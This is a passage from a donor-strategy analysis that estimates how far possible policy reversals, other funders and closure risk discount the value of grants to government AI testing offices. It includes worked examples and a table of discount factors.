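When the future is uncertain, they use the expected length of time. In the illustrative example with r = 0, the office's extra capacity lasts 4.94 years on average. If there is a 40% chance that another funder would have paid for the same thing, the expected time without the donor is 1.97 years. The donor adds the remaining 2.96 years, so contingency is 0.6. The grant is worth 2.96b, or 37% of the 8b it would seem to be worth if we ignored reversals and other funders.

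The discount factor accounts only for persistence, not for whether a grant was needed. A donor might apply a careful factor of 0.62 and still greatly overvalue a grant that several other funders were eager to make. Even so, such a grant can do some good, because it frees those funders to spend their money on something else.

Sometimes a grant only speeds up work the government would have done anyway. If the government would have built the same capacity in year 4, the grant adds only the first three years of capacity. A reversal in year 7 would then destroy the capacity with or without the grant, so the donor can ignore that reversal. The factor for the first three years is 0.83.

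Failed attempts to change policy often succeed later, which reduces how much difference an earlier win makes. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied American local referendums on preserving land. Places where a measure barely failed later held about half a referendum more on average, and passed about 0.28 more, than places where one barely passed. Perhaps a quarter of the effect of a narrow win would therefore have come later anyway. A donor who helps Congress write the US center into law in 2027 should likewise count only the years gained over a later success, not the statute's whole life.

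After an election, donors also tend to fund the same things. Founders Pledge found that climate funders responded to Trump's 2016 victory largely by supporting cities, and it expected lawsuits and local work to attract money again after 2024. It saw better opportunities in work that few others would fund. It had already acted on that view before the 2024 election by giving $7.5 million to DEPLOY/US, a group that builds support for climate action on the political right. For AI offices, the work with fewer other funders may be winning over people who could be in power after the next election.

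### Grants that change the risk

Some grants change the hazard of reversal itself. Suppose a testing office produces one unit of benefit a year, faces the illustrative hazards and retains nothing after a reversal. A grant that makes the office 5% more productive for eight years adds about 0.25 units. A grant that lowers the hazard in year 3 from 30% to 20% adds about 0.44 units, because it protects all of the office's work, not just the part the donor funded. Lowering that hazard by about 6 percentage points would add as much as the first grant.

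The ranking changes if 40% of the benefit survives a reversal. Making the office more productive then adds 0.31 units, while protecting it adds only 0.26. Both figures assume the grant succeeds. The less of the benefit a donor expects to survive, the stronger the case for protecting the office rather than improving its work.

Founders Pledge calls a related idea *swayability*. It compares a donor to a voter, who is most likely to decide an election when each side has a 50% chance of winning. A policy with a 10% or a 90% chance of passing is much harder to influence. By the same reasoning, a rising risk that an AI office will be closed makes defending the office more valuable until closure becomes more likely than not, even though it makes adding to the office's capacity less valuable.

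Founders Pledge multiplies four quantities: swayability, the importance of the policy, how much donors in particular can influence it, and how much extra money would add to what others already spend. Advocacy for the US center could score high on swayability but low on influence if the decision depends on a dispute inside the White House that no outside group can affect.

Founders Pledge now makes reducing political risk a large part of its climate strategy. AI donors have another reason to be careful, because an office's opponents can attack the donors' support. In the example, raising the hazard in year 3 by 6 points would cancel the gain from making the office 5% more productive. A donor who expects opponents to react this way may do better by funding work that the office uses but does not depend on.

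### A steep discount or a mild one

Donors who favor a steep discount can point to the Energy Department, where an administration attacked capacity that careful forecasters had treated as safe. They can also argue that fear of a reversal does damage before any reversal happens. Ackva and colleagues noticed a similar effect among fossil fuel producers, who plan around the rules they expect a future administration to restore. Researchers may likewise avoid an office they expect the next president to gut. If this lowers the yearly benefit by 10% while the office is intact, the illustrative factor with r = 0 falls from 0.62 to 0.56.

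Those who favor a mild discount can answer that none of the five AI offices has closed, several have larger budgets than before, and the recorded reversals left much of the testing in place. They can also argue that the most important years may come soon.

The two sides could agree on the hazard and still reach very different answers. The table gives the discount factor over eight equally important years, assuming the same hazard each year.

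| Yearly hazard of a first reversal | r = 0 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 15% | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Lowering the hazard from 20% to 10% adds between 0.07 and 0.22 to the factor, while raising the retained fraction, r, from 0 to 0.7 adds between 0.25 and 0.41. Within these ranges, the two sides' disagreement depends more on the retained fraction than on the hazard.

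The value of r also has to match the kind of reversal the hazard covers. The 10 to 20% range includes small losses, so combining it with r = 0 treats a narrower mandate as a closure and gives a factor of 0.52 at 15% a year. At the 7% a year estimated earlier for closure alone, the factor would be 0.73 even if a closure left nothing.

If half of all future reversals are closures that leave nothing and the other half each remove 30% of the benefit, r averages 0.35 and the factor at 15% is 0.68. If all of them are partial losses, like those so far, the factor is 0.85. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether future governments will keep trimming these offices or start dismantling them. Three years of experience support the view that they will keep trimming, but throughout that time each office was under leaders who had some use for it.

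The discount also depends on what the donor wanted the funding to achieve. When the US center's public reports stopped, a donor who wanted the public to see test results for American models lost nearly everything, so r was close to 0. But the testing itself continued, so a donor who wanted government experts to examine those models lost much less.
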